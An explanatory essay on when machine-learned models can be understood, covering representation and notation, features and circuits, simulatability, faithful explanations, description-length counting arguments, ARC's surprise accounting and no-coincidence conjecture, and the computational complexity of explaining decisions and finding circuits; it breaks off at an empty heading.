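# Human-legible problem representations and when machine-learned models can be understood

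## What it means to understand a learned model

A learned model is a program, such as a spam filter, image classifier or chatbot, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a person wrote. Engineers write the training procedure, which adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of such programs, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Whether a person can work out afterwards what a model learned depends partly on the model and partly on the problem representation, meaning the objects, variables and permitted steps used to state and work on a problem.

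### One game in two notations

In the game of number scrabble, two players take turns picking from the numbers 1 to 9, and nobody can pick a number that is already gone. The first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who also studied how people solve problems, introduced the game under that name in 1969, as Waszek (2023) recounts in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*

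Suppose Ann holds 2, 4 and 8, Bob holds 5 and 6, and it is Bob's turn. To see who is winning, a reader has to add. Bob needs a 4 to make 15 with his 5 and 6, but Ann has it. Ann can make 15 by adding a 9 to her 2 and 4, or a 3 to her 4 and 8, and both numbers are still free. Bob can take only one of them, so Ann can win with the other.

Now write the nine numbers in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal sums to 15. On the right is the same position, with X for Ann and O for Bob:

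```
2  7  6        X  7  O
9  5  1        9  O  1
4  3  8        X  3  X
```

This game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 sum to 15, and they are the eight lines of the square, so every move or win in one game corresponds to a move or win in the other. Ann has three corners, and the left column and bottom row are both open, so anyone who played noughts and crosses as a child can see that Bob will lose.

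*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two ways in which representations can be equivalent. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a person can infer everything in each one from the other. They are also computationally equivalent if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. The list of picks and the marked square are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent, because a player can see a threat on the square but has to calculate it from the list.

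The difference affects how easily people learn the game. In *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998) had 90 undergraduates play versions of it against a computer until they drew ten games in a row. Every version used the same program, and a student could draw only by choosing even numbers (the corners of the square) on the first two moves. The number version was significantly harder to learn than the versions with lines or colours. More of the students who played with numbers also got their ten draws by repeating one fixed sequence of moves, apparently without noticing that other even numbers would have worked equally well. The rules were identical in every version, so the difficulty came from the notation, although learning to play a game is different from reading a computation that a machine has already done.

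### Neurons, features and circuits

Most of the research on reading learned models concerns neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, its neurons, and each neuron outputs a single number, its activation. In the image-recognition network that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined in *Zoom In*, a neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. Leaving out a constant that networks usually add to the total, this gives:

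activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the outputs of the previous layer and the w's are the weights learned in training. The arithmetic is simple, but a large network is hard to understand because it has billions of weights and none of them is labeled with what it does.

Researchers therefore look for units larger than individual weights. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that the network represents in one neuron or in a pattern across many. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together do one identifiable job. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in a middle layer that responds to cars. It becomes active when features for wheels are active in the lower part of its field of view and features for windows are active in the upper part. This short description of the circuit replaces a long table of weights. Mechanistic interpretability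 is the attempt to find many more such descriptions, and so to recover a network's algorithm from its weights and activations.

The car neuron is an easy case. One layer later, the same network spreads its car feature over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Another of its neurons is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to things that look unrelated, in this case cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which a reader cannot consider separately. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that networks overlap their features in order to store more of them than they have neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) still lists this as a hypothesis.

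Researchers disagree even about what the word "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that it is used for single neurons, directions in activation space and components of circuits, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that someone can identify across different contexts. By that definition, a network may use concepts that people have no word for, which matters more for legibility than the ambiguity of "feature" does.

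### Four kinds of understanding

Understanding a model can mean being able to carry out its steps, predict its outputs without running it, explain why its method works, or check that it is correct. Small examples show that a person can have some of these abilities without others, but they often occur together, which makes it easy to take one as evidence of another.

Anyone can predict what a sorting program will return for the list 7, 2, 5 without knowing which sorting method it uses. Someone who knows exactly why long multiplication works still cannot name the product of two twenty-digit numbers without working it out. A schoolchild may do the calculation flawlessly with no idea why the carried digits come out right, and the students who drew ten games by rote were in much the same position. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, a person can confirm this with one multiplication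 but learns nothing from the check about how the program found the factors.

Checking one answer also takes much less work than checking a method on every possible input. Barez and colleagues point out that tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot show that it lacks one.

Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a less artificial case, in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Presumably the asthmatic patients in the data had survived more often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The pattern fit the records, and a doctor could state it in a sentence, apply it and predict with it. But a hospital that relied on it to decide who needed urgent care might have withheld the treatment that produced the pattern. To see this danger, a doctor would have to ask why the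 pattern held.

Prediction in particular comes in degrees. For Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, a person grasps what a model does to the extent that she can, for example, change an input and foresee the effect, or picture the overall shape of the function. Linear models do well on this measure. Such a model has the form

f(x) = β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and raising x₁ by one always adds w₁ to the output, whatever the other inputs are. One weight therefore tells the reader about the model's behaviour everywhere. In a neural network the same nudge can do different things in different places. Even linear models get harder to grasp as the number of inputs grows, and Räz treats this as a general fact about models of every kind.

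Researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation, which can cause confusion. For legibility, an explanation is an account of a computation that lets a person predict what it does and say why it does it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, use the word more broadly. They argue that adding complexity to an explanation may make it worse or harder to understand, but it remains an explanation, so a true and complete account counts even if no one can follow it. They therefore consider neural networks already explainable, even if their complexity makes them harder to understand. They reserve "interpretation" for turning one explanation into a more understandable one, which is what most people are asking for when they demand that a model be explainable.

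### Simulatability, and whether it asks too much

Lipton separated three things that researchers had been calling transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one node of a decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The third, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

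Simulatability does not reliably favour the models that people think of as simple. Lipton concedes that a "reasonable" time for working through a model is subjective, but adds that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity might cover only several orders of magnitude. A linear model with enough inputs, or an unwieldy list of rules, can therefore be less transparent than a compact neural network. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, may be far too big to take in as a whole even though any single case follows a short path through it.

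The more serious complaint is that the standard rules out the models people most want to understand. The online essay *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* makes this argument using Monte Carlo tree search, a game-playing method that tries many continuations and favours the moves that led to good results. A person who could step through a strong tree search in reasonable time could play as well as the program. No one can, so the search is opaque by this standard, even though its method can be described on a page. Lipton similarly worried that some arguments against black-box models seem to exclude any model that could match or surpass people on complex tasks.

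The essay instead proposes a weaker requirement, which it calls theory simulatability. A person studies the algorithm for a few hours, then gives up all access to it, and must be able to run it with a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Tree search meets this requirement, but a neural network doesn't unless it is tiny, because nobody can memorise the weight matrices. In the comments, one reader pointed out that large decision trees fail for the same reason, and another suggested that the real issue is compressibility, meaning whether the algorithm has a description short enough to remember.

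A commenter also challenged the original objection, arguing that training might discover a very simple rule that no human had thought of but that people could easily follow. A model could then be both superhuman and simulatable. This seems right in principle, since people may be able to follow a rule they failed to find, though the commenter added that deep learning does not work this way. Strict simulatability does exclude models whose advantage comes from doing more steps than a person has time for, such as tree search.

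### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

If nobody can follow every step, people must rely on a shorter account, which can sound right but be wrong about how the model works internally. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually does, and merely plausible if it only gives a convincing account of the outputs. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. The second model is trained to produce explanations like those people give, without checking them against how the first model chose.

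Another of his examples suggests how to tell the difference. If the only orange objects in a set of training images are basketballs, a classifier may learn to label every orange object a basketball. "It is round and has seams" would be a plausible explanation of its answers on ordinary photographs of basketballs, but the classifier would also label an orange traffic cone a basketball, which would show that the explanation is wrong.

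Changing the inside of the model is a stricter test than changing the input. Olah and colleagues argue that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. For a family of neurons that respond to curves, they set all the weights by hand according to their own account of the circuit, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. This is good evidence that their account is faithful, but it does not prove that the account is complete. They did not understand the role of many smaller weights, and they could not rule out rare cases in which something other than a curve activates the neurons.

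### Legible to whom, how fast and for what

The magic square helps only people who know noughts and crosses. Larkin and Simon stress this because they count the reader's procedures for searching a representation and drawing inferences from it as part of the representation. A chess expert sees an open file, a column of empty squares running towards the opponent's side, where a beginner sees only separate empty squares. Someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic and English in Roman letters will struggle with Russian in Roman letters. Training can presumably remove such difficulties, with effort, so a specialist may easily read a representation that a newcomer cannot.

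Time also matters. Given a few minutes, anyone can list the eight winning triples of number scrabble and play from the list, which removes most of the square's advantage. Purpose matters too. Waszek imagines a university that shelves its student files by identification number. Finding a file is quick for a student who knows the number and slow for one who has forgotten it. Shelving by name reverses this and makes new files harder to add. Waszek concludes that one can compare representations only relative to a way of using them. The same holds for models. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision, while an engineer who must vouch for the model on new cases needs to know much more.

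A model is legible if a person with stated knowledge can read it, in a stated time, well enough for a stated use. When people can't read a model, its weights may be a poor notation, like the list of picks in number scrabble, for a computation that has a readable form nobody has found yet. Or the computation may have no readable form, since most functions have no short explanation, and changing the notation won't help. We need evidence of how often each is true of the models people actually train, and for which readers.

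## Theory: which computations have a short explanation

Most functions have no short explanation in any notation. The proof is a short counting argument that uses description length. Texts in any language, such as English or a programming language, can be written as strings of 0s and 1s. An object's description length in that language is the number of bits in the shortest text that specifies the object exactly. If the texts are programs that print the object, this number is its Kolmogorov complexity.

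### Counting the descriptions

A function that takes ten yes-or-no inputs and returns a yes or a no has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible input combinations. A table with one output bit for each combination therefore specifies the function completely in 1,024 bits. Each way of filling in the table gives a different function, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions.

Very few of them have a description even 100 bits shorter than the table. There is one string of no bits, two strings of one bit, four of two bits, and so on up to 2⁹²³ strings of 923 bits. Together that makes 2⁹²⁴ − 1 strings. Each string describes at most one function, so the share of functions with a description under 924 bits is less than

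2⁹²⁴ / 2¹⁰²⁴ = 1 / 2¹⁰⁰

which is less than one in 10³⁰. Even a saving of more than ten bits is possible for fewer than one function in a thousand.

A better language cannot change this. It can give any particular function a short description, but there are too few short descriptions for most functions to have one. Allowing mistakes doesn't help much either. If a description only has to be right on nine inputs out of ten, it covers every function that differs from the one it describes in at most 102 places, which is fewer than 2⁴⁸⁰ functions. All the descriptions under 500 bits together then cover fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, which is still a negligible fraction.

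Parity is one of the rare exceptions. The sentence "Output 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1." specifies it in 46 characters, or 368 bits at eight bits a character. The same sentence works for twenty inputs, where the truth table has more than a million bits.

The choice of language can make a very large difference for a single function like this one, though it cannot help the average function. A decision tree for ten-input parity needs 1,024 endpoints, because changing any one input flips the answer, so every path must test all ten inputs. Someone with only the tree, or only the column of outputs that begins 0110100110010110, has a complete record of the function but may never notice the rule.

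### Why trained models are different

The counting argument is about functions picked at random, which no model can learn. If every output in the table came from a coin toss, seeing 1,000 of the 1,024 rows would give a learner no information about the remaining 24. A model that does well on cases it has not seen must be using some regularity, and any regularity makes a shorter description possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, equate structure with compressibility. In their view, training data inherit structure from the world, and models generalise to the extent that they pick up that structure. Models trained on randomised data may memorise the data but never learn to generalise.

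Whether a network is legible depends on whether there is an account of what it computes that is much shorter than its weights. A network that sorts black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Compared with a table listing the output for every input, even a billion weights are a very short description, but nobody can read them.

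Training may favour computations with short explanations. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) draws on a theory which predicts that Bayesian inference will sometimes favour a simpler, less accurate model over a more complex, more accurate one. The paper treats this mainly as a danger, because a simple solution that fits the data may be the wrong one for people's purposes. A bias towards simplicity would make trained models easier to describe than random functions, but we can't tell from the theory how much easier.

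Almost any trained model also has a short description that is useless as an explanation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Reproducing those weights would also require the training images, but some models need no training data. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, noted in 2026 that the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reconstruct it.

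AlphaZero is simple when measured by description length. But a person who knew the whole training recipe still couldn't say why the program prefers one move to another, because the only way to use the recipe is to repeat the training. Winer suggests, as a half-formed idea, that a better account might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

### Short but opaque, long but readable

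Description length doesn't measure how easily a reader can understand a description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which may hold the same information as the original file in fewer bits without helping anyone understand it.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow has considered what would follow if P equalled NP, a question he returned to in *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023). P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. If they were the same, Fortnow argued, a computer could find the smallest possible circuit for a task such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. People would then have the most compact solution possible without knowing why it worked. The circuit might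 even be harder to read because it is so small, since one gate may have to do several jobs.

Ryan Williams, another complexity theorist, replied that P = NP would help. The same fast methods could find the shortest formal proof that the circuit does its job, as well as proofs of other true claims about it. People might not understand these proofs, but software could verify them. Fortnow accepted much of this and concluded that people might not understand how the circuit works but could still answer any question about it.

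The method would find a proof quickly only if a reasonably short one exists, and someone would first have to state the question in a formal language, so "any question" is an overstatement. A person who doesn't know how a circuit works may also not know which questions to ask. Williams's reply does show that people can check much more than they can understand, since they can be certain that the circuit is correct without knowing why.

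Fortnow then suggested that stronger programs might explain themselves. In his example, Google Translate had used male pronouns when translating an obituary of the mathematician Vera Sós from Hungarian, which has no gendered pronouns. ChatGPT corrected them and, when asked, said that Vera is a female name. A commenter asked how Fortnow knew that this was an explanation and not more statistical imitation. ChatGPT's answer was plausible, but nothing in the exchange tested whether it was faithful to how the model had chosen the pronouns.

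Understanding can also fail when a person knows every rule. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has argued since the 1980s, and at length in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), that many simple systems are computationally irreducible: nobody can find out what they will do with much less work than running them. His best-known example, rule 30, acts on a row of 0s and 1s. Check whether a cell's left neighbour is 1, and then whether the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. If exactly one of these checks succeeds, the cell below is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Starting from a single 1, the rule gives:

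```
        1
       111
      11001
     1101111
    110010001
```

A child can apply this rule, but the middle column soon looks random, and when Wolfram wrote, the only known way to get its thousandth entry was to compute the rows above it. He had no proof that a shortcut was impossible, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question. Irreducibility concerns exact outcomes, so rougher predictions can still succeed, such as that about half of a long stretch of the middle column will be 1s. If parts of a trained network are irreducible, people might understand its method perfectly and still have to run it to learn its answers.

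But long programs can be readable. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and presumably nobody has read them all. An engineer who wants to fix a keyboard driver reads the driver and the descriptions of the functions it calls. For a reader with one question, the length of the relevant part matters more than the length of the whole program. Names and comments also make code longer but easier to follow. Web developers often run their scripts through a tool that removes comments and shortens names, which makes the scripts shorter but much harder to read.

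### The case for pessimism

One reason to expect trained models to be illegible is how people choose problems for machine learning. If someone had found a short rule for deciding how much to lend a customer, the bank would have programmed it. So the problems left for machine learning may mostly be ones with no efficient explanation. The bank's model may weigh thousands of small facts about the customer against the records of millions of other borrowers, possibly without any single fact determining the amount.

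That nobody has written a rule is weak evidence that no short rule exists. Some problems are too boring for people to look for one. A person could probably learn to price a new brand of bottled water in a few weeks, but few people want to, and training a model takes less effort. In other cases, a short rule may exist that nobody has thought of. Parity, for example, would look hopeless to someone who had the column of outputs but never thought of counting the 1s in the input.

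Physicists needed enormous amounts of data to establish that the Higgs boson exists. Most people could not follow the reasoning, but society still treats the result as understood because some specialists can. By that standard, a bank's model would count as understood if a few trained people could follow it, although it is hard to see who would spend years becoming an expert on a single bank's model.

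Pessimists can also argue from expertise. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, combined a tree search with neural networks. The search is easy to follow because it consists of sequences of board positions. But much of the program's strength comes from the networks' judgement of positions, which condenses experience from a huge number of games. Human masters also seem to rely on judgement they can't put into words, and a master who had to play only moves she could justify would probably play worse. A program that had to give reasons could search for a few continuations that happened to agree with its judgement, and these might convince a listener without showing where the judgement came from.

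This is a good reason to distrust explanations that experts or programs produce on demand, but a weaker reason to think that their judgement has no explanation. Researchers can change a single connection in a neural network and observe the effect, which nobody can do with a Go master's brain, so they don't have to depend on the explanations the network produces.

Lillicrap and Kording argue from the complexity of the tasks themselves. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Lillicrap and Kording know of no similarly short list of rules for Go, and they expect that any small set would leave out a lot of useful information. They report that networks that classify photographs do not readily compress below about 100,000 free parameters, and that even the compressed networks are not understandable.

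Lillicrap and Kording argue that the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying how networks learn, since the learning rules fit on a few pages.

One can accept the point about balloons and still reject the conclusion. An encyclopedia doesn't compress into a few principles either, but anyone can look up "balloon" in it. A network that stored its facts in separate, findable places would also be long but readable, so readability depends less on how much knowledge a network holds than on how the network arranges it. The learning rules explain how the network came about, but not what it will do with a particular photograph.

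Lillicrap and Kording also propose a useful test of understanding, which is whether people could write a working network without training it. Olah and colleagues later did this for one family of curve-detecting neurons by setting the weights manually. Those neurons are a small part of one network, but the result shows that people can sometimes write parts of a network by hand even if they can't write the whole.

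### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the opposite view as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In their picture, the concepts a machine uses partly overlap with the concepts people understand. People don't understand some of the machine's other concepts at first, but can with effort or a good translation. They might never understand the rest, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. Under the strong form of the principle, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems. Under the weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour.

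They acknowledge that they offer no argument that either form is true. They claim that research on interpreting networks needs at least the weak form to be true, because it will stall if the important concepts are mostly alien to humans.

The idea behind the principle comes from the physicist David Deutsch and rests on an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Similarly, any mind that can explain things may be able to understand any other such mind, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as notebooks. But imitation and understanding are different abilities. A person with a pencil could carry out every step of a neural network without learning why it works, and a billion multiplications at one per second would take more than thirty years.

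The principle covers only systems with "implicit explanatory knowledge" in some "explanatory complexity class", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of that class to future work. The principle needs some restriction, because the counting argument rules out optimism about arbitrary computations. But if the class were defined as "systems that people can explain", the principle would be true by definition. For the word "most" in the weak form, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring how much of the variation in a network's behaviour people can account for. An explanation could score well on this measure and still miss a rare behaviour that does great harm.

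Some uses of explanations don't depend on human readers. ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use to estimate, for example, how often a model will do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows that such an explanation may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. If ARC succeeds, even trained models full of alien concepts could have explanations that are useful for safety.

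### Surprise accounting

To look for explanations automatically, ARC needs a way to score them. Jacob Hilton described one in 2024 in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It measures how surprising a fact remains once someone has the explanation, and charges the explanation for every coincidence that it has to take for granted:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

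Both parts are in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit.

Hilton's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit receives all eight inputs and combines them through AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some connections. A final gate joins the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

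With no explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR adds one bit, because it could have been an AND. But an OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so the surprise of each TRUE falls to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. Over 256 inputs that comes to 106.25 bits, and adding the one bit for the gate gives a new total of 107.25.

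The NOT gates also follow a pattern when each connection in the top half is paired with its partner in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs, only one connection has a NOT gate, while in the other seven pairs the two connections match. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair. The pattern implies that the two halves tend slightly to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to about 0.78, barely enough to justify the extra bits.

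Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs of gates, so this observation adds seven bits to the explanation. By De Morgan's laws (for example, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)"), the bottom half is now the negation of the top half, so one of the two is always true and no surprise remains.

| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation (bits) | Surprise left (bits) | Total (bits) |
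|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pairing of AND with OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Hilton could tell that there was nothing more to find because he had built the circuit himself. He chose the top half at random, copied it in negated form and joined the halves with an OR. Nobody has this knowledge about a trained network, so he suggests comparing the total surprise of an explanation with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

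A language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama" has memorised a fact, and the reasons for that fact lie in American politics, not in the network. The method also covers this case. According to ARC, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of such behaviour if no other explanation has lower total surprise. This fits the encyclopedia case well, but the score doesn't measure how easily people can understand an explanation. The 23-bit explanation is easy to follow because people can sum it up as "one half negates the other", but another explanation with the same score might have no such summary.

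The example is unusual in that the best explanation is also a proof. ARC expects proofs to be too demanding for large networks, because a proof has to rule out every accidental interaction between the parts. In its heuristic explanations, ARC instead assumes that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Similarly, someone who knows of no pattern in the digits of π would guess that a tenth of them are 0s, and revise the guess if a pattern turned up.

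### The no-coincidence principle

Surprise accounting is of little use if striking behaviour often has no explanation. ARC's hope that such behaviour does have one comes from a principle about mathematics. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) argued that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He therefore believes that the digits of π are evenly distributed, though nobody had proved it when he wrote. Any bias would need a reason, and almost all the reasons he can imagine would have produced a visible bias within the first million digits.

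One of his examples shows the principle at work. The number e raised to the power π√163 is

262537412640768743.99999999999925…

which is absurdly close to a whole number. There is a reason. The number equals a sum whose first two terms are 640,320³ and 744, both whole numbers, and whose other terms are tiny. The example is also a warning, because someone who had seen only the first twelve decimal places might have concluded that the number was exactly whole.

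Gowers applies his principle only to sufficiently natural statements, since anyone can make up a contrived statement that is true by luck. Hilton hopes to replace this appeal to mathematical taste by counting the possible statements. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 statements. If each had a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true by luck, and there is no need to look for reasons. The principle applies when coincidences are much more common than chance predicts. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* objects more broadly that Gowers's account is in tension with complexity-theory theorems about deduction and proof.

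ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, 2025) turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. The circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The striking property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

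The conjecture is that there is a fast algorithm that takes a circuit and a hint, such that every circuit with the property has a reasonably short hint that makes the algorithm accept, while 99% of random circuits have no such hint. The hint serves as a reason why the circuit has the property. It need not be a proof, because the algorithm may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it accepts few random ones.

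Neyman reports experiments in which the structure of small circuits with the property immediately showed why they had it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to find.

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every fast checking algorithm either misses some circuit that has the property or accepts too many random ones. Neyman points out that the proof would not have to identify a particular circuit that has the property for no reason. If NP = coNP, every true claim of this kind has a short proof, which could serve as the hint, so the conjecture would hold. A refutation would therefore be a major result, since it would normally show that NP and coNP differ, which implies that P and NP differ too.

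An easier way for the conjecture to fail is for the property to turn out to be common among random circuits. The property would then not be a striking coincidence, and Hilton says that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture, though he thinks this very unlikely. The conjecture could also be true for an uninteresting reason. ARC dropped an earlier version, about circuits that always output 1, partly because a checker could pass the test by trying a few inputs, without any hint about the circuit's structure. If the current version is true in the way ARC hopes, Neyman expects it to be neither provable nor disprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics.

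ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network is also a striking coincidence. Its training error is far lower than that of a network with random weights, so by the same reasoning something in its weights should explain the difference. Neyman writes that a refutation might lead ARC to lose faith that networks are explainable and to change its research direction.

Even if the principle holds, some details will have no reason behind them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a circuit with 100 inputs, of which only the first ten affect the output. The circuit outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. An explanation should include the fact that only ten inputs matter, but the 49% is luck, and the only way to discover it is to check all 1,024 combinations. ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights than on finding and using the structure that training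 adds. In June 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of the second kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

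## Theory: how hard explanations are to find, and whether there is only one

A network may have a short explanation that nobody can find. Complexity theory measures how the work of solving a problem grows with its size, usually in the worst case. An algorithm counts as fast only if its running time on every input stays below some fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for the hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for one of them would give fast algorithms for all of NP. The obvious way to solve such a problem is to try every combination, but 30 yes-or-no choices have about a billion combinations, and 60 have about a billion times more.

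### Explaining a single decision

Many people believe that decision trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) tested this belief in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* by asking how hard it is to answer certain questions about a single decision made by each kind of model. The models they studied take yes-or-no features as input and give a yes-or-no output.

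Suppose a bank uses this tree to decide on loans:

```
Has a job?
  yes: Has savings?
         yes: APPROVE
         no:  Has a guarantor?   yes: APPROVE   no: REFUSE
  no:  Has a guarantor?          yes: APPROVE   no: REFUSE
```

Maria has a job, savings and a guarantor. The bank approves her loan after asking only about her job and savings. Together these are a sufficient reason for the decision, because anyone who has both gets a loan. Her guarantor is also a sufficient reason, and a smaller one, because anyone with a guarantor gets a loan. The smallest sufficient reason is therefore a feature the bank never checked in her case.

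One can also ask for the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the decision. Maria would have to lose two, her guarantor and either her job or her savings. Or one can fix some features and count how many of the possible applicants with those features get a loan. Of the four with a job, three do.

The table shows how hard each question is as the models grow. The results for trees also hold for a more general kind of diagram in which branches can rejoin.

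| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few features must change to reverse the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

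A fast algorithm for a coNP-complete problem could also be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than anything in NP, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

Neural networks are never easier than the other models here, which fits the common belief, but neither trees nor linear models are easier on every question. The bank's rule shows why the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find in a linear model. Written as a score, the rule gives one point for a job, one for savings and two for a guarantor, and the bank approves anyone with at least two points. This score gives the same decision as the tree for all eight possible applicants. We can explain Maria's loan by adding up the points for her features, largest first, until the total is high enough even if she had none of the others. Her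 guarantor is worth two points, so it is enough on its own.

The same procedure works for any linear model. In a decision tree, checking one proposed reason is quick, but there is no such ranking for choosing which one to try. Two notations for the same rule make different questions easy to answer, as with number scrabble and the magic square.

Counting in linear models is also less difficult than the table suggests. Barceló and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can approximate the count to any desired accuracy, which is impossible for neural networks under standard assumptions. They don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to human readers.

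### Finding a circuit

The questions about Maria concern a model's inputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about a network's neurons. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are set to zero. The whole network always qualifies, so the hard part is finding a small circuit.

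Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete if the circuit has to match the network on only one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on every input. The problem is still hard when the network has only a few layers. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Finding the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output is similarly hard.

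A computer can do some searches quickly. It can find the neurons that respond to every picture in one set and to none in another. It can also find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit together with one neuron whose removal would make it insufficient. It can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back.

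A popular automatic method for finding circuits works in much the same way, removing components whose effect is small. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it probably finds quasi-minimal circuits. If so, one neuron in the circuit is certain to matter, but many others may do nothing useful.

### Do the worst cases matter?

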